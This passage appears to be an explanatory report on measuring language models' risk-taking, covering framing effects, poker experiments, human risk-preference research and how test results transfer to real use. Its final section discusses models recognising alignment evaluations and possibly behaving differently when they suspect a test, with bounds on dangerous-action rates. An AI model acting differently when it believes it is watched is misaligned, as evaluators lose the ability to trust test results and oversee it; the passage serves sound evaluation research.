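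Framing can have a similar effect. Ge and colleagues estimated σ for GPT-4.1 at 0.79 (interval 0.52 to 0.95), which implies risk aversion, when the gambles had stated probabilities. When the same gambles appeared as lists of past payoffs, the estimate was 1.53 (interval 1.44 to 1.59), which implies risk seeking. However, the utility model predicted GPT-4.1's choices poorly in both formats, so neither estimate describes GPT-4.1 well. The leading reasoning models changed much less between formats.

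In poker, the ranking of models depends on the size of the forced bets. Rong and colleagues raised these bets in three steps, from 10 to 200 chips, while keeping each player's starting stack at 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered about 4.8 percentage points fewer hands with each step, or roughly 14 points in total, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. Judging by the study's win rates, Claude entered about 31% of hands at the lowest level, so at the highest it would have been about as selective as Gemini, the most cautious model. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often. A single number for each model would leave out these differences. The share of hands a model enters also depends on how well it judges its cards.

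Models' willingness to take risks depends on the kind of risk too. *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models* (2024) used a questionnaire covering five areas of life. The models were more willing to take social and recreational risks, such as moving to a new city or playing a dangerous sport, than risks in the other areas.

Psychologists have found much the same problem in people. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Self-reports correlated only weakly with behaviour in tasks such as lotteries. But the self-reports shared a general factor, which also predicted real risky activities such as smoking and was highly stable in the 109 people who returned after six months.

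Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, compared six behavioural tasks in 1,507 people. The tasks gave different estimates of how much risk people would take, how people ranked against each other, and what their prospect-theory parameters were, partly because people used different strategies in different tasks. The researchers suggest that people may construct their risk preferences when asked about them.

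The human results do not justify relying on self-reports from language models. A person's report draws on years of remembered behaviour and agrees with what the person does in real life. Developers train language models directly on how to talk about themselves, and nobody has shown that a general factor in their self-reports predicts what they do as agents.

Retesting a language model after six months with the same weights, settings and prompt measures only sampling noise, which was about 1% of the variance in the 50-model study. A more demanding retest compares successive versions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models questions that psychologists had developed to reveal human biases. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions about preferences, including attitudes to risk, and the newer Claude 3 Opus did so for four.

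With a uniform prior, a result of one in six gives a credible interval of 4–58% and four in six gives 29–90%, so six questions are weak evidence about these two models. The pattern across model families is more informative. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers about preferences became more human-like, while those about probabilities and forecasts became more rational. A risky choice involves both preferences and probabilities, so an estimate from one version may not hold for the next.

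An evaluator can still make precise statements about a narrow disposition, such as how a given version of a system chooses between sure and uncertain amounts of money within a stated range. For broader dispositions, reporting a separate estimate for each task family is safer. A hierarchical model can also estimate the system's general tendency, but with four weakly correlated task families, the interval around that estimate will rightly be wide.

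### From the test to real use

The studies differ from real use in ways that their intervals do not capture. In the poker study, Rong and colleagues told every model that it was in a closed research simulation and that the decision involved no real money, so that the models would not refuse to gamble. Their results directly describe only how models play when told that nothing is at stake.

To test for transfer, Ouyang and colleagues had the original and fine-tuned versions of Mistral read 9,348 transcripts of companies' earnings calls. For each transcript, the model rated how the company planned to change its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The original model averaged 0.124, while the version trained on all three kinds of example, which had also bet the least, averaged 0.001. The researchers interpret this as excessive caution carrying over to a realistic task.

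At least half of that version's scores were exactly zero, which the study assigns to both "no change" and "no information is provided". The model may instead have stopped extracting information from the transcripts. Even if the forecasts were cautious, the result would be weak evidence about risk-taking, because judging a company's plans is not a choice between a safe and a risky option.

Awareness of being tested is a more serious obstacle to transfer, especially for dangerous actions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not mean the model was convinced or acted differently as a result. But if suspicion does change behaviour, nearly all the test episodes record how the model behaves when it suspects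 a test.

Let r_s be the rate of dangerous actions when the system suspects a test, r_u the rate when it doesn't, and q the share of episodes in real use in which it suspects one. The rate in real use is then

q r_s + (1 − q) r_u,

even if the tasks are otherwise identical. The test provides plenty of data on r_s, very little on r_u and none on q. Take again the example of 1,800 independent scenarios with no dangerous action, which gives an upper bound of 0.17%. If the system suspected a test in 96% of them, only 72 scenarios provide evidence about r_u, and the upper bound for r_u is 4.0%.

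Even that bound is optimistic. The 72 scenarios are not a random sample, because those that don't arouse suspicion may also be the least tempting. The evaluator also has to detect suspicion from what the model writes, and a model can react to signs of a test without mentioning them.

Evaluators can measure part of the effect of test awareness by running each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and comparing the rates of risk-taking. A large difference would show that awareness matters. A small difference would be reassuring only if the more realistic version made the model less likely to detect the test, which evaluators have to check separately. Monitoring real use gives direct evidence of the rate there, provided the monitor can recognise risky actions.

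An interval computed from test episodes does not account for a change in behaviour outside them. To make a claim about real use, an evaluator has to assume how much the rate could change, and should state that assumption separately from the interval. For example, if the test supports an upper bound of 0.17% and the evaluator assumes that the rate in real use is at most ten times the rate in the test, the upper bound for real use is 1.7%. The factor of ten is a judgement, and running more test episodes would not support it.
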